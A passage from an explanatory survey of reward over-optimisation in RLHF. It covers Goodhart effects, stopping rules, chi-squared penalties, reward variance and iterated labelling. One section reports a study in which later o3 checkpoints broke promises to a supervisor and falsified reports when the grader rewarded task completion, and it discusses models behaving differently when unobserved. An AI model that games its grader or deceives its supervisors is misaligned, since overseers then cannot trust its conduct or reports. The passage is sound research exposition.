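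Almost all of this policy's outputs are the same as before, so the target hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score at an arbitrarily small distance from the original policy, with no real gain on the target. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy 0.15 nats away could raise the average error by at most 0.55.

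If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed. This generalises the reassuring result from the normal model, but independence matters as much as the tails. In the three-answer example, no error is larger than 5, so there is no heavy tail, but the target still falls because the large errors all belong to bad answers.

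Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. One gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They then searched for text with an unusually high score. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.03 points, so it would be a poor way to exploit a KL penalty. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the results on random text were less clear. Still, the results suggest that these reward models have light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues think that errors related to the true value explain the fall in Gao's experiment.

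### Following the proxy into a wall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation for tasks with a finite number of situations and actions. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward function rises fastest in one direction.

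At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the target's, the target rises too. But the policy eventually reaches a side of the shape, because it can't take any action more than 100% of the time. Training must then move along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which can lower the target.

Suppose the target's direction is 60 degrees to the left of the proxy's, and the wall turns the path 50 degrees to the right. Each unit of movement along the wall raises the proxy by cos 50° = 0.64. The path is now 110 degrees from the target's direction, so the same movement changes the target by cos 110° = −0.34. Every new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the target becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

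If the designers know that the angle between proxy and target is at most θ, they should therefore stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. A path that has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's steepest direction gains cos φ times as much per unit as the steepest path. In the worst case, the target's steepest direction lies θ to the other side of the proxy's, so the target falls once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. In the example, sin 60° is 0.87 and the gain along the wall is only 0.64 of the steepest, so training should stop at the wall.

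Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any target within the permitted angle might start to fall, even if the actual target would have kept rising. It also needs an upper limit on θ. For a learned proxy, the designers may be able to estimate this limit from the learning method and the amount of training data. If measuring the target is practical, they can estimate the limit directly.

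### A guarantee based on correlation and distance

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee that doesn't require normal distributions or linear relationships. It uses r, the correlation between proxy and target across the starting policy's behaviour, which for a chatbot means the answers it wrote before optimisation.

Measure both in standard deviations from their averages under the starting policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

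proxy = r × target + √(1 − r²) × remainder.

Under the starting policy, the remainder has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the target. Averaging over the new policy's outputs and rearranging gives

target gain = (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × average remainder) / r.

The danger is that the new policy raises the proxy mainly through the remainder. How far it can do so depends on how much it has changed. Let w be the number of times more likely an output is under the new policy than under the old one. The average remainder under the new policy equals the average of (w − 1) × remainder under the old one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of (w − 1)², since the remainder has a variance of 1. The average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence, χ², another measure of distance between policies. So

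target gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Suppose the proxy has risen by 1.5 standard deviations and χ² is 4. If r is 0.8, the bound is (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or about 0.38, so the target must have improved by at least that much. If r is 0.5, the bound is (1.5 − 0.87 × 2)/0.5, or about −0.46, so the target may have improved or become worse.

These figures are close to those for choosing the best of nine or ten answers when proxy scores are normally distributed. For best-of-n sampling, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which gives the following values.

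| Answers compared | KL | χ² | Proxy gain | Lowest r that guarantees a target gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 3.24 | 0.99 |

In the normal model, any positive correlation would be enough in every row. Without assuming normality, the required correlation rises quickly with optimisation pressure because rare outputs come to matter more.

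The three-answer example nearly reaches the guaranteed lower bound, so the bound is not overly pessimistic. With r at 0.87 and 100 answers, the bound is a target gain of 1.7 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 2.0. With 1,000 answers, the bound is a loss of 3.4, and the actual loss is 3.2.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose a penalty on the square root of χ² instead of on KL divergence. If the starting policy produced an output once in a million times and the new policy produces it 1% of the time, this adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence but 100 to χ². A χ² penalty would also be large for the heavy-tailed policies described above, whose χ² is in the tens of thousands or higher.

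In their experiment with a chatbot, a large reward model again supplied the true score. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. When the researchers added a penalty and used the true score to choose the best strength, the policy reached 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the result mainly shows that having a penalty helps. They didn't train directly on the large reward model for comparison, because they found that strong enough optimisation could exploit it too.

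In tasks with many steps, small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome, so Laidlaw and colleagues also penalised changes in the situations that a policy reaches. In a simulation of insulin treatment where the proxy put too much weight on cost, policies trained with penalties on actions alone did no better than the starting policy. Those trained with penalties that included the situations achieved most of the improvement possible with the true reward. For a chatbot that writes one answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, but they may differ for agents that use tools over many steps.

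### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model's scores must differ enough between the outputs that the language model is likely to write. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, so if a thousand likely answers score almost the same, it does little to favour any of them. A higher correlation or a better ranking of outputs therefore does not always make a reward model more useful for training.

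They call the variance of these scores reward variance. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

In the main experiment, a strong reward model supplied the true reward, and the researchers trained several other reward models on its preferences. They also made a version that ranked perfectly but had compressed scores, and put all the rewards on the same scale.

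| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Correct rankings, model's own answers | Correct rankings, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each kind | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect rankings, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

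The version with compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers had made flat on purpose, so the exact values mean little.

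This is consistent with the case for low-noise proxies, because the useful spread corresponds to σ_P in the formula for proxy quality, not to sampling noise. A judge who added random points to every score would increase the variance without teaching anything. The slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe would occur even without noise, because their theorem assumes exactly calculated updates.

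High variance also makes a language model learn a reward model's mistakes faster. In a second experiment, training against the public reward model with the highest variance raised that model's score most for every language model, but the reward model was inaccurate, and training against it did not raise the true reward most. Even in the main experiment, the advantage of the high-variance proxies was temporary, because the true reward levelled off earlier with them and sometimes fell. Variance matters less for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so a proxy that ranks answers perfectly always picks the best one sampled.

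### Models that follow the grader

In all the cases so far, training could find errors in the proxy even if the language model knew nothing about how it was graded. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy deliberately manipulates its proxy. More recent models can reason about what a grader probably checks, which would let them pursue a high score under almost any reward.

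*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes reward-seeking more common. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. When the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a model that aims for a high score behaves like one that aims to help its users, so the researchers put the two aims in conflict.

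They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish.

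| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, four versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead described a conflict between the preferences of users and the leadership, behaviour changed much less during training.

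The results suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards, though the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. One possible explanation for the trend is that later versions absorb the documents better, but the researchers checked this and other explanations and found none that accounted for the results. The run had no safety training, so the figures do not show how often the released o3 would break a promise.

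This makes it harder to check a proxy against the target. If a model follows the grader, the proxy and target may correlate highly on its graded outputs, but the model could behave quite differently when it expects no grading.

### Stopping early, staying close and asking people again

Early stopping works well if the company can measure the target often enough to find the peak. In Yang and colleagues' science run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% over the last 200 steps. Their remedy was to ignore a random part of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same one every time. This raised the late average to 57.4%, still ten points below the ordinary run's peak. That peak is the highest of about 30 noisy checks, so the winner's curse inflates it, but probably by much less than ten points.

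Proxy scores alone are not enough to locate the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the expected true score has at most one peak under best-of-n sampling and similar methods, and it gives a way to calculate the best stopping point. But that calculation needs a sample of true scores, which are harder to obtain than proxy scores.

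Distance penalties have a mixed record. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Better Call Reward* reports that a legal model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, when the reported KL divergence was still below 0.01. The model may have moved further than it appears, because training software often reports KL divergence per token (a word or part of a word). If it did so here, the total for a 500-token answer would be almost 4 nats, about the same distance as choosing the best of 100 answers.

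Another approach lowers the reward model's score for an output when that score is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracted an estimate of this uncertainty, and accuracy on the mathematics problems then kept improving as the number of answers grew. But such methods can be too conservative. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a standard method that optimises for the worst case reached a lower peak true score than ordinary reinforcement learning.

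Fresh human labels address the cause more directly, because people can judge the new kinds of answers that training produces. The formula from Gao and colleagues predicts that splitting a training run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances from each round add up to d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with small language models, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation decreased each round, but only slightly after about the third, and some remained after the fourth. Combining the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the last reward model four times as much data. But reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also did much better than the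 first one, which suggests that it helps to label the policy's current answers.

It was also safest to restart the language model from its original version in each round, because new labels often failed to correct a model that had already learned to exploit the old reward model. Real human labels would be noisier than those in this experiment, and people can prefer answers that only look good. Fresh labels also cannot reliably remove a tendency to do whatever the grader rewards, because when the labels are right, a model that pursues the score earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intended.
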